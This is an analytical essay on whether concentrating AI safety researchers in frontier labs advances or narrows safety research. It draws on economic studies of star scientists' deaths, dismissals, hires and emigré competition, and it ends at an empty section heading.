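# Does concentrating elite talent in well-paid AI labs advance or stall safety research?

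## Where safety researchers work and how concentration could help or hurt

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or the pursuit of goals their developers never intended. The core of the field is alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and follow the limits their developers intend. Safety researchers also work on interpretability, examining the inner workings of a trained model to learn how it arrives at its answers, and on evaluations, testing what a model can do and how it behaves. Others build systems that monitor models in use, or safeguards that stop people from using them for, say, a cyberattack.

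Much AI safety research happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These labs offer pay that universities and nonprofits cannot match, and they have hired many of the field's best-known people. Economists would call this concentration, meaning that a growing share of a field's researchers, weighted by skill where possible, works for a few employers. Defenders of concentration expect faster progress when able people work closely with each other and with the models they study, while critics expect the field to become narrower. No study has directly measured how concentration affects alignment progress, so the evidence has to come from related cases, such as scientists who lost a leading colleague and academics who left for industry.

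### What the work takes

Safety research needs people, computing power and access to models, and the labs do not have the same hold on all three.

Safety research has plenty of newcomers, and the fellowships that train them turn away more than nine in ten applicants. The shortage, if there is one, is of experienced researchers who can pick good problems and supervise others. These are also the people labs are most likely to hire away.

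Computing power matters because even a modest experiment may require running or retraining a large model many times. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This estimate covers only one week at one company. It is also a poor measure of effort, because Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training frontier models, according to a Chinese news report on the same figures, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

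The labs also don't own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working supply at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta probably used less than half. An outside group with enough money could therefore rent a good deal of computing power, but for most such groups the obstacle is the cost.

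Model access, meaning what a researcher may do with a frontier model, is harder to buy and comes in degrees. Almost anyone can query a released model by sending it text and reading the reply. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. Reading a model's internals requires its weights, the numbers that make up the model, which many labs keep private. Watching a model as it trains generally requires working at the company. Evaluators can do useful work with queries alone, but interpretability researchers need the internals, so they have to join a lab, reach an agreement with one, or study a model whose developer has published the weights.

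### Employers and headcounts

Outside the labs, safety researchers work for nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute, and a handful of small companies such as Goodfire, which works on interpretability. These organizations are independent of the labs to varying degrees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But its work depends on model access and free usage that AI companies supply.

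*Safety Research & Resources*, a reference wiki from the EA Crux Project, reports the totals of an itemised 2025 count of people at organisations that brand themselves as AI safety organisations. The totals are about 600 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time make one) in technical research at 68 organisations, growing by 21% a year, and about 500 more in governance and policy. The compiler found organisations through web searches and estimated the staff of each from its website. For the labs, the compiler also used published research agendas and papers, and estimated 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

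These numbers are almost certainly too low. The list counts 10 researchers at the Berkeley centre, but a member of the centre estimated that there were 18. The list also omits many academics who work on safety problems but don't belong to a safety organisation. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which EA Crux Project cites for comparison, says "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, a figure that includes researchers at the big labs and in universities.

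The best-known figure for safety staffing at the labs themselves comes from a March column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's digest of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. OpenAI accounts for about 200 of them and xAI for two or three. Olson called the estimate rough and did not disclose a counting method, and it is unclear whether the total includes policy staff or the trust-and-safety teams that deal with abusive users.

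Two other sources allow a partial check of Olson's figures. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine companies, reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. That fits Olson's figure, although xAI did not answer the institute's survey, which may explain some of the lack of evidence. Olson's figures fit less well with Anthropic's own account. Excluding OpenAI and xAI, Olson's total leaves about 170 people for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, whereas Anthropic's *Policy* page refers to "hundreds of people" at that company alone who work to safeguard against AI's downsides. Anthropic is probably counting a broader set of jobs, but it gives no breakdown.

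The labs' share of safety researchers depends heavily on which count is used. In the 2025 list, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI hold 85 of 620 technical posts, about 14%. Replacing those 85 with Olson's 373 raises the labs' share to about 41%. The 41% figure mixes two years and two definitions, and the 14% figure includes only 15 people at OpenAI, where Olson counts 200, so the true share could lie anywhere in that range or somewhat outside it. Both figures also weight everyone equally, while the claim that Anthropic employs most of the field's talent depends on weighting people by skill.

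### Three questions in one

Whether concentration advances or stalls safety research depends on whether joining a lab raises researchers' output, how their move affects those left outside, such as former colleagues and students, and whether the field ends up studying different problems.

Concentrating researchers can raise a field's output while reducing its breadth, meaning the number of distinct problems and approaches it pursues and how evenly it spreads its effort over them. Suppose a field has ten researchers, each producing one unit of useful work a year, spread over six problems. Five of them join a lab, where better equipment raises their output by half. The other five lose their best collaborators and produce a fifth less. Total output rises from 10 units to 11.5. But suppose also that the lab puts its five recruits on a single problem, and the field now covers three problems instead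 of six.

How much that loss matters depends on what kind of problem alignment is. If the main approaches are sound and the remaining work is to apply them to each new generation of models, extra output at the labs makes up for a good deal of lost breadth. If nobody yet knows which approach will work, a field that puts most of its people on two or three ideas is taking a large risk. Experts disagree about which is the case. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute questioned two of the dominant approaches, interpretability and monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, arguing that "detection is not prevention". They were judging the companies' strategies, not measuring how narrow the field has become.

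### Five channels

A researcher's choice of employer can affect the progress of the field in at least five ways.

Spillovers are the effects one researcher has on the output of others. Researchers who work near each other catch each other's errors and share methods that never get published, so a group of strong researchers may achieve more together than apart, while the places they left may achieve less.

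Gatekeeping is the influence leading figures have over what others work on. They review papers, advise funders and choose whom to hire, and inside a lab they also decide which projects get computing power. When they judge well, they save the field from wasted effort, but they can keep a promising idea out for years if they are stubborn.

Pay may lead people to work harder or to take up a subject they would otherwise have ignored. It also affects which researchers work at a lab. A lab that hires people who were already prolific will look productive even if it hasn't made them more so, so any comparison of lab researchers with others has to account for how productive they were before they were hired.

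Companies have commercial reasons, and sometimes safety reasons, to withhold what they learn, which limits how widely results spread. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows this happening even with a cooperative company. Anthropic invited METR in, let it interview staff and gave it internal data over about 11 weeks. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could speed up rival developers. Outside readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The assessment covered the pace of AI development, where labs have the most commercial secrets, and a lab may well be more open with a finding about alignment. Staff may also become wary of talking to outsiders. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers*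 (2026) reports that the three, dismissed in the autumn of 2026, warned that their dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and from working with independent experts, though this prediction comes from one side of a dispute.

Access to models and computing power is the strongest argument for working at a lab, and it may be getting stronger. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. Claude "led" work when it carried out most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. If safety work follows the same course, researchers inside a lab will gain a capable assistant and the computing power to run it, often before outsiders can use the same model. Outsiders can also lose access to models already released. In June 2026 the US Commerce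 Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, as the Future of Life Institute recounts, and access returned only in July. Labs can narrow the gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. This would help the evaluators who are admitted, but it would do little for a university group that wants to test its own idea.

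### How economists measure the loss of a colleague

Separating these channels from one another and from coincidence takes care. Much of the relevant economics research uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected group.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A star, meaning a researcher at the very top of a field by citations, funding or prizes, dies unexpectedly. (Each study sets its own threshold for who counts as a star.) Before the death the star's coauthors published 10 papers a year between them, and afterwards they publish 9. A matched group of similar scientists, who never worked with the star, goes from 10 papers to 10.5 over the same years. The estimated effect is

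(9 − 10) − (10.5 − 10) = −1.5 papers a year.

Looking only at the coauthors would show a loss of 1 paper and miss the growth they would probably have shared in. The two groups don't have to start at the same level. If the comparison group had gone from 12 papers to 12.5, the answer would still be −1.5. The method does require that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if the star had lived. Nobody can observe that directly, so economists check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in the years before the death. The event must also not affect the comparison group. This is a serious problem for AI safety, because a few labs recruit from the whole field at once and it is hard to find a group of safety researchers unaffected by their hiring.

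Economists study unexpected deaths because scientists' ordinary job changes may be related to how their departments are doing. A star may leave a department because it is already in decline, and the colleagues' output would then have fallen anyway. An unexpected death has no such link to how the colleagues were doing. Neither does a mass dismissal, if a government removes scientists for their religion or politics without regard to how productive their departments are. In both cases economists can treat the timing as close to accidental and attribute the later change in the colleagues' work to the loss.

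Unlike a researcher who dies, one who joins a lab keeps working, perhaps with better equipment, and may publish, can still answer former students' emails, and may one day return. The loss to former colleagues is therefore probably smaller than after a death, and the new employer's gain has to be counted against it. The loss can be larger, though, if the recruit brings former colleagues along and shrinks the old group further. A senior post at a well-funded lab may also strengthen a leader's control over a field, which death would have ended.

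## What colleagues lost when leading scientists died or were dismissed

Some of the best evidence on how much a leading researcher contributes to other people's work comes from the life sciences, where scientists coauthor many papers. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) tracked the coauthors of 112 eminent US life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research.

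Azoulay and colleagues began with 10,349 elite scientists, about 5% of the field. Scientists qualified by meeting any of seven criteria, including research funding, citations, patents, membership of the National Academy of Sciences and early-career prizes. The economists selected the 248 who had died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger, and had still been publishing or winning grants. They then used obituaries to remove 136 whose colleagues could have expected the death, in most cases because of cancer. Many of the remaining 112 died of heart attacks, and others died in car crashes, plane crashes or diving accidents. On average, the 112 died at 57 and had published about 140 papers.

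The stars had 5,267 coauthors on the faculty of American medical schools, an average of 47 each. These were established scientists, and many ran their own laboratories. Most had only a loose tie to the star. The average pair had written fewer than three papers together, and more than nine years had passed since the last one.

To estimate what the coauthors would have published had the star lived, Azoulay and colleagues tried to match each one with a similar coauthor of a star who had not died. They matched scientists on when they had earned their degree, how much they had published, how often and how recently they had worked with their star, and how heavily that star was cited. They found matches for 5,064 of the 5,267 coauthors. The output of the two groups had followed similar trends before the death, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison.

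### Size and timing of the loss

Azoulay and colleagues weighted each paper by its journal's impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite the journal's average article. By this measure, the coauthors' yearly output fell by 8.2% after the star's death. Part of the fall came from papers they would have written with the star. When the economists left out joint papers, the fall was 5.3%, which was still statistically significant.

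The loss built up slowly, becoming statistically significant only three or four years after the death, and the coauthors showed no sign of recovering. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that it took time to use up the star's last ideas, and that many coauthors may have felt the absence only when they next applied for a grant, typically after three to five years. Grief would probably have caused a sharp fall at first and a recovery later instead. The economists also assigned made-up dates of death to the comparison group and found no effect.

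Coauthors who had no other elite collaborator lost about 15% of their output, while the most distinguished, such as members of the National Academy, lost almost nothing. The effect was largest for scientists early in their careers and disappeared among those more than 25 years past their degree. Among coauthors who were themselves in the elite pool, the number of papers in the most-cited 1% fell by 15%, more than twice the fall in papers overall. Azoulay and colleagues had citation counts for individual papers only for this group.

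A loss of 5% sounds small, but a star has many coauthors. Take a star with 47 of them, the average in the study. The coauthors had published 88 papers each by the time of the death, about 24 years into their careers, or a little under 4 a year. If the 5.3% fall applies to a plain count of papers, the number of papers they no longer write comes to

47 × (88 ÷ 24) × 0.053 ≈ 9 a year.

The star's 140 papers, over an assumed 30-year career, average a little under 5 a year, so by this count the coauthors' combined loss is about twice the star's output. This overstates the loss to science, because a paper counts once for each of the 47 who would have coauthored it. If two of them had coauthored each lost paper, the loss would be four or five distinct papers a year, about the same as the star's output. But the 47 exclude coauthors who worked outside medical schools and those whose names were too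 common to match with confidence, so more people were affected.

A star's death may also have hurt scientists in the comparison group, because the coauthors of elite scientists make up 65% of the field. When Azoulay and colleagues kept only scientists at least three steps apart in the coauthorship network, the estimated fall grew slightly, from 8.2% to 9.2%.

### Why the coauthors published less

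A researcher who joins a lab takes only some things away from old colleagues, so it matters which loss caused the fall in output.

One possible loss is the star's skills, but Azoulay and colleagues found little sign of it. If a team had depended on the star to run a certain kind of experiment, the survivors would have struggled to finish their projects, and those who worked most closely with the star would have suffered most. Coauthors with ten or more joint papers, and those who had published with the star in the previous three years, did slightly worse than the rest, but the differences were not statistically significant. The closest collaborators may even have written more papers without the star than before, perhaps because they found new partners, though this estimate is imprecise.

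Stars may also help their coauthors by influencing who gets money, jobs and space in journals, but Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that this explained the loss. If it did, a death would mostly shift resources from one group of scientists to another, and science as a whole might lose little. Collaborators lost no more than others when the star, or one of the star's coauthors, had recently sat on a review panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research. Former trainees also lost no more than other collaborators, although one would expect a mentor to look after them. Collaborators of stars who linked otherwise separate groups of scientists lost a little more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

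The economists could not test whether stars had influence over journal editors, so they did not rule out gatekeeping altogether. They also studied only collaborators, and a star who helps collaborators may also keep outsiders away.

The clearest difference was in how close a coauthor's research was to the star's. The National Library of Medicine tags biomedical papers with keywords from a list of about 25,000. For each coauthor, Azoulay and colleagues calculated what share of the keywords on recent papers also appeared on the star's, leaving out joint papers. The quarter with the most overlap lost far more than the others. The economists give the fall for this group as 12.2%, but that seems to be only the extra loss. Their regression has a coefficient of −0.067 for all coauthors and a further −0.115 for the closest quarter, which together imply a fall of

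1 − e^(−0.182) ≈ 17%,

against 6.5% for the rest. The gap is only just statistically significant. Coauthors of heavily cited stars also lost more than other coauthors, although the evidence for this is weaker still, while coauthors of heavily funded stars did not. Both results fit the view that the coauthors were missing the star's ideas and not the star's money.

The roughly 12% of coauthors who worked at the same institution as the star lost about as much as those who worked elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison could hide a real benefit from working side by side, because an institution may compensate local colleagues for the loss.

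Some personal contact does seem necessary. In the life sciences, the important positions in an author list are first and last, so two people who have only appeared together in the middle may hardly know each other. Coauthors with only this kind of link to the star had no net loss. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that a star supplies ideas to a loose network of people working on similar problems, wherever they are. They call their case circumstantial, which seems right because it rests on comparisons between subgroups, several of which are imprecise.

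Stars also differ in how much they help other scientists. In *Reconceptualizing Stars*, Oettl (2012) studied the coauthors of 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008. Oettl judged productivity by citations and journal quality, and helpfulness by how often other scientists thanked the immunologist in papers in *The Journal of Immunology*. The table shows the change in coauthors' journal-weighted output after a death, relative to the change after the death of a scientist who stood out on neither measure. It excludes papers written with the scientist who died.

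| Type of scientist | Number who died | Change in coauthors' output |
|---|---|---|
| Productive and helpful | 35 | −16% |
| Helpful, with average productivity | 28 | −14% |
| Productive, with average helpfulness | 17 | no significant change |

After a helpful scientist died, the number of papers by their coauthors fell no more than after an ordinary scientist's death, but those papers appeared in weaker journals and drew fewer citations. The largest and clearest declines followed the deaths of scientists whom others had thanked for advice and criticism. The deaths of those who supplied cells or antibodies had a smaller effect, presumably because coauthors could find another supplier, and the deaths of those who gave technical assistance had no measurable effect.

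The result for productive but less helpful scientists rests on only seventeen cases. Oettl also could not separate sudden deaths from expected ones, and authors sometimes thank powerful people out of politeness. Still, a ranking by citations alone would treat the first and third groups in the table as equals, even though their coauthors fared very differently.

### Colleagues and students in the same department

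Most of the coauthors in these studies worked at a different institution from the star. To learn how such losses affect colleagues in the same department, economists have studied the dismissal of professors in Nazi Germany. In April 1933 the new government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, calculates that 18.3% of mathematics professors lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, among them John von Neumann and Richard Courant. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost nobody.

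These losses were unrelated to how well a department was doing. 小野塚's (2012) Japanese review of Waldinger's research, *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, adds that most scientists did not know whether their colleagues had Jewish grandparents. They therefore probably treated those colleagues like any others before the Nazis came to power. Most of the dismissed scientists soon emigrated, and their joint work with those who stayed almost stopped.

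Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, used the dismissals to test whether the scientists who stayed became less productive, with data on physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Their productivity did not fall, even when they had lost very distinguished colleagues. Waldinger had expected it to fall, according to a profile by the publication-data company Clarivate. In the abstract of an early version of the same title, Waldinger reported that professors depended strongly on good coauthors, though not on good departments. That would agree well with the American results, but Waldinger left it out of the abstract of the published article.

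Doctoral students depended much more on their department. Waldinger followed people who earned a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938, and compared those whose departments lost professors with those whose departments did not. He measured a department's quality by the average number of citations per professor. A fall in quality of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much departments differ) lowered a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of ever becoming a full professor by 10 points. It also reduced the student's lifetime citations by 6.3, compared with an average of about 11.

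Established professors had their own research programmes and contacts elsewhere, but students who lost a supervisor had few such contacts. Because most of the exiles left the country quickly, they could rarely go on supervising unofficially. Most of their posts also stayed empty for years, so later students suffered as well.

Departments as a whole became much less productive, even though the remaining professors published as much as before. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2012) found that losing 10% of a department's scientific talent lowered its productivity by about 0.21 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment to Allied bombing lowered it by only 0.05. Applied to AI, this comparison understates the importance of equipment, because a 1930s mathematician needed little more than a library and a safety researcher may need thousands of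 chips. Part of the damage from losing scientists came from recruitment, since departments that had lost their best scientists found it harder to attract other good ones.

### What a department gains by hiring a star

In *How stars matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) studied the opposite case, in which a star joins a department. They followed evolutionary biologists at 140 universities in the United States and Canada from 1980 to 2008, and defined a star as someone in the top 10% by citation-weighted papers. During that period, 106 of the universities recruited at least one star. After the first star arrived, average output among the department's other scientists rose by about 46%.

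Hardly any of this came from people who were already there, whose output did not change on average. Agrawal and colleagues found that existing staff who had cited the star's work before the move roughly doubled their output, and much of the increase seems to have come through collaboration with the star. But they made up only 9% of existing staff. The output of the other 91% appeared to fall, perhaps because money and new posts went to the star's subject, though this decline was not statistically significant.

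The main gain came from new recruits. Their average quality, judged by their publications before joining, rose by 64%. Most had already been publishing at another university for several years, so one department's gain was largely another's loss. Agrawal and colleagues say their findings fit redistribution among departments better than overall growth.

The department also moved towards the star's topic. Related scientists produced about 6% of the department's citation-weighted output before the star arrived, and the estimated effects imply a share of about 18% afterwards. Output on other topics also grew, but much more slowly. This may be a sensible way for a single department to specialise. But if most of a field's best recruits follow a few stars to a few employers, the whole field could become narrower without anyone being told to drop a topic.

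The rise in output was confined to departments outside the top 25. In the top 25, the combined output of everyone other than the star did not change, and the scientists already there published about 46% less than before, based on the study's coefficients. Other changes at those departments may account for some of this. A frontier lab that already employs many of the best people in its field probably resembles a top department, so it may gain little from the next star beyond that person's own work.

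These results are less secure than those from deaths and dismissals, because stars choose where to go. A large donation, for instance, could pay for both a star and other improvements to the department. Agrawal and colleagues found no rise in output before the star arrived. They also found no matching rise in developmental biology at the same universities, though one would expect such a rise if the whole university had become richer. They still advise caution about cause and effect.

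### Gathering stars in one company

When work depends on confidential information, sharing an employer could bring benefits that sharing a university department did not, and these studies cannot capture them. A safety researcher at a lab may not be free to describe an unreleased model to a friend at a university. Academic biologists could share their ideas with anyone, which may be why distance mattered so little to them. Distance was also mattering less over time. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2013), in *Collaboration, Stars, and the Changing Organization of Science*, found that the top fifth of evolutionary biology departments produced about 75% of citation-weighted papers in 1980 and only about 60% in 2000, while output became more concentrated among the top individuals. Researchers at a lab are also more likely than those in a department to work on related problems, and in evolutionary biology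 the colleagues who gained were those doing related work.

That is a reason to expect larger spillovers inside labs than inside departments, but it is an inference and applies only to some of the work. Two researchers who study a model with published weights can collaborate just as well from different cities. Much of the apparent benefit of gathering people together may also come from recruitment. If each star attracts the next, the lab's safety team improves, but the field gains only if those people do more at the lab than they would have elsewhere, or if they would otherwise have left safety research.

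How much coauthors outside the lab lose depends on how closely a job move resembles a death. If a move were as damaging as a sudden death, then on the figures in the worked example, a star who used to write about 5 papers a year would need to write 10 to 14 at the lab to keep the total number of papers steady. That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Azoulay and colleagues also examined the 136 stars whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated. Their coauthors' total output fell by less than 4%, and the number of papers those coauthors wrote without the star did not decline. People who know that a collaborator is leaving can finish joint projects and find new partners. A researcher who accepts a job at a lab normally gives some notice, though a few weeks is much less than many of these coauthors had.

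A lab can also reduce the damage by letting employees keep giving outside coauthors criticism and advice, which Oettl's results suggest is what coauthors miss most. Reading an outsider's draft takes a few hours and need not reveal anything about the lab's models. Rules that prevent such conversations could do harm that never shows up in the lab's own output. Early-career researchers with only one well-known collaborator would be most at risk, since their counterparts in the life sciences lost the most.

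Teaching is harder to replace. A researcher who leaves a university for a lab may still mentor junior staff, who may learn more there than they would have as students. But the lab chooses whom to train and on what, and the students left behind need another supervisor in a field where experienced ones are scarce. If the German results carry over, these students will lose more than the researcher's fellow professors will. The loss will also take much longer to appear, so a count of safety papers in the first few years after a wave of hiring would miss most of it. Waldinger could measure it in Germany because the students' careers, some of which lasted into the 1980s, were over.

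## How fields changed after a leading scientist died

Coauthors publish less after a star scientist dies, but most people in a field have never worked with its star. If the star's presence was keeping some of them out, the field could benefit from the death. The physicist Max Planck believed that new scientific truths are accepted because their opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea using the deaths of 452 eminent American life scientists between 1975 and 2003.

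The 452 came from a pool of 12,935 elite scientists, chosen by much the same criteria as in the study of coauthors. All 452 had recently published or held grants when they died, at a median age of 61. About half died after a long illness and 41% suddenly. The earlier study relied mainly on sudden deaths, but here the economists used both kinds, which gave them a larger sample. The main results held for each kind.

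### Drawing a subfield around a paper

Azoulay and colleagues defined a star's area using the "related articles" function of PubMed, the National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers. The function scores the similarity of two papers from the words in their titles and abstracts and from the library's keywords. It ignores citations and shared authors. A definition based on those would have picked out the star's friends and admirers and missed strangers working on the same problem.

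For each star, they took the papers from the star's last five years of life that listed the star as last author, the position life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. The articles related to each paper made up one subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who died in 2003, was the last author of 12 papers in his last five years. One of them, a 1998 article in *Science* on how yeast forms spores, had 72 related articles. Some were by Herskowitz's collaborators and others by people he may never have met.

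The 452 stars yielded 3,076 subfields, which had an average of about 76 articles each by the time of the star's death. Half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star shared no articles. A subfield in this sense is closer to a single research question than to a discipline, and interpretability would contain many of them.

To find control subfields, the economists looked for papers from the same journal and year whose last author was a star who was still alive. The papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two stars had to be within five years of each other in age. The yeast paper had ten matches, including an article on hepatitis C by Alan Perelson of Los Alamos National Laboratory. The articles related to each match formed a control subfield, and there were 31,142 control subfields in total. Activity in the two sets of subfields had followed the same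 path up to the death, even though the economists had not used activity to choose the matches.

They then made a difference-in-differences comparison. They left out the star's own papers and sorted the rest by whether any author had ever published with the star. They could identify only authors who worked at an American medical school or had NIH funding, so some articles by foreign or industrial collaborators were put in the wrong group. This probably made the contrast between the groups look smaller than it was.

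### Who moved in

After a star's death, articles by collaborators fell by 20.7%, while articles by everyone else rose by 8.6%, the same figure as in the 2015 working paper. Total activity rose by about 5%, an increase that could be due to chance. The large fall and the small rise are compatible because collaborators had written only about 11% of the articles. Out of every 100 articles that would otherwise have appeared, the estimates imply

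11 × (1 − 0.207) + 89 × 1.086 ≈ 8.7 + 96.7 ≈ 105.

Both effects grew with time, and five years after the death the extra articles by non-collaborators fully offset the drop in collaborators' articles. The number of NIH grants supporting collaborators' articles also fell, by 23%, while the number supporting non-collaborators' articles rose by 12%.

The extra articles were unusually influential. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each article by its long-run citations against all biomedical articles from the same year. Non-collaborators published 38% more articles in the top 1%, 26% more in the next 4%, and 13% more in the 20% below that. Their output in the bottom three-quarters did not clearly change. Articles in the top 1% are rare, so even a 38% rise means few extra articles in any one subfield.

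The economists measured how much of each author's earlier work belonged to the subfield. They found that the growth came mostly from people who had done little or no work there before, rather than from the star's rivals. Many of these newcomers were established scientists who had been working on something else.

These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on other literature. The number of articles that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by 14%, while the number that cited it did not rise. The number that never cited the star rose by 16%, twice the increase for those that did. The newcomers also relied more on recent work. They seldom overturned earlier findings and mostly added new approaches alongside the old ones.

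It is less clear that science as a whole gained. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their articles in the star's subfield replaced articles they would have written elsewhere. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) concluded in the abstract of their working paper that stars "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long". They left that sentence out of the published article and declined to draw policy conclusions. Subfields that had been losing momentum before the death gained the most, which fits the original conclusion. But the deaths of older stars had little effect, and those deaths should have mattered most if stars stay too long.

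### What had kept the newcomers out

The stars' own power to refuse outsiders grants or space in journals cannot explain the result. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH review panel in the five years before they died, and only three had edited a journal. Leaving these few out hardly changed the results. In an article for ProMarket, an economics website, the economists say they rule out the possibility that stars used their influence to control entry. That goes a little too far, because a star can also reject a rival's work as an anonymous referee, and the study has no data on refereeing.

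The economists next tested whether the star's standing discouraged outsiders from entering the subfield, and whether the star's surviving collaborators kept them out. They grouped the subfields by various characteristics and estimated the rise in non-collaborators' articles for each group. The table gives the results, with an asterisk where the change is statistically significant at the 5% level. The last five rows cover only the more heavily cited half of the stars, because most of the entry by outsiders followed their deaths.

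| Characteristic of the star or subfield | Change where it was low | Change where it was high |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | +4% | +13%* |
| Star's grant funding | +1% | +18%* |
| Star's share of the subfield's articles | +7%* | +13%* |
| Similarity of the subfield's articles to one another | +22%* | +7% |
| How tightly its authors collaborated with one another | +14%* | +7% |
| Number of the star's collaborators on NIH panels | +14%* | −8% |
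| Editorials written by the star's collaborators | +16%* | +9% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19%* | +9% |

The first three rows support the idea that outsiders avoid challenging a dominant figure. The contrast is sharpest for grant funding, and for the other two measures it could be due to chance. The remaining rows suggest that a close circle of collaborators can keep discouraging newcomers after the star dies, especially if they help decide who gets funding. The economists used editorials as a stand-in for editorial posts because they had no full record of who sat on journals' boards. Azoulay and colleagues call the evidence on close-knit subfields tentative and warn that all these comparisons are correlations. Subfields with powerful collaborators may differ from others in ways that also affect how many people want to join.

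Formal barriers can still matter where they exist. In January 2026 arXiv, the online repository where AI researchers commonly post their papers, tightened its rule that newcomers need an endorsement to post. *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science* (2026) estimates that the change cut the entry of newcomers by 21.4% in computer science and by nearly half in economics and quantitative biology. The effect in mathematics and physics was small and could have been due to chance. A drop in newcomers does not necessarily mean a drop in good research, since some of those turned away may have had little to add. But the study shows that a modest requirement can keep many people out, especially in fields where newcomers have few connections.

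### Crowding among mathematicians

New arrivals can also push out people who are already there. Until about 1990, Soviet mathematicians worked in near isolation from the West. The authorities opened their letters and required them to get special permission to publish abroad, so the two communities specialised in different topics. On integral equations, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers for every American one, but in statistics they wrote only 0.06. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with about 7 for the American mathematicians already there.

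Some Americans benefited at once. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had spent 20 years asking everyone in the country who might know how to solve a certain problem, without success. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) asked whether these gains outweighed the extra competition. They compared Americans whose earlier topics overlapped with Soviet ones to those whose topics did not, before and after 1992.

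Competition won. An American whose mix of topics matched the Soviet mix perfectly lost 0.13 papers a year relative to one whose mix was unrelated to it. Over the 17 years to 2008 that comes to

0.13 × 17 ≈ 2.2 papers,

or about a third of an average American's output. Very few people were near that extreme. Among Americans who supervised doctoral students, the average correlation with the Soviet mix was only 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers over the whole period. But the quarter of Americans with the greatest overlap also produced almost a fifth fewer papers in the most-cited 10%. Those who coauthored with an émigré escaped this decline, although the émigrés may simply have chosen stronger partners.

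Early-career mathematicians suffered most. Those with a large overlap became much more likely to stop publishing. If their university hired an émigré, they also became about 10 percentage points more likely to move, usually to a less productive institution. Older mathematicians at the same universities were no more likely to move than before.

Borjas and Doran argue that the Americans gained ideas, but that a shortage of posts and journal space outweighed the gain. The number of full-time faculty with doctorates in American mathematics departments that awarded doctorates grew only from 6,008 in 1990–91 to 6,147 four years later. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in the United States, and all refused. Losses were also larger in countries that received more émigrés and in those whose mathematicians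 competed more in international journals. The émigrés largely replaced work that Americans would have done. Between 1992 and 1999, the two groups together published 9,245 papers a year, close to the 9,482 that earlier trends would have predicted for the Americans alone.

In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran found that many American mathematicians responded by moving away from the fields that received the most émigrés. *Labor Market Mobility in "Idea Space"*, Picker's (2013) summary of the working paper, reports that people entering the profession avoided these fields for the next two decades. Mathematicians who switched fields took longer to produce their next paper, and those with tenure or a high output were less likely to switch.

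### When a star joins a lab

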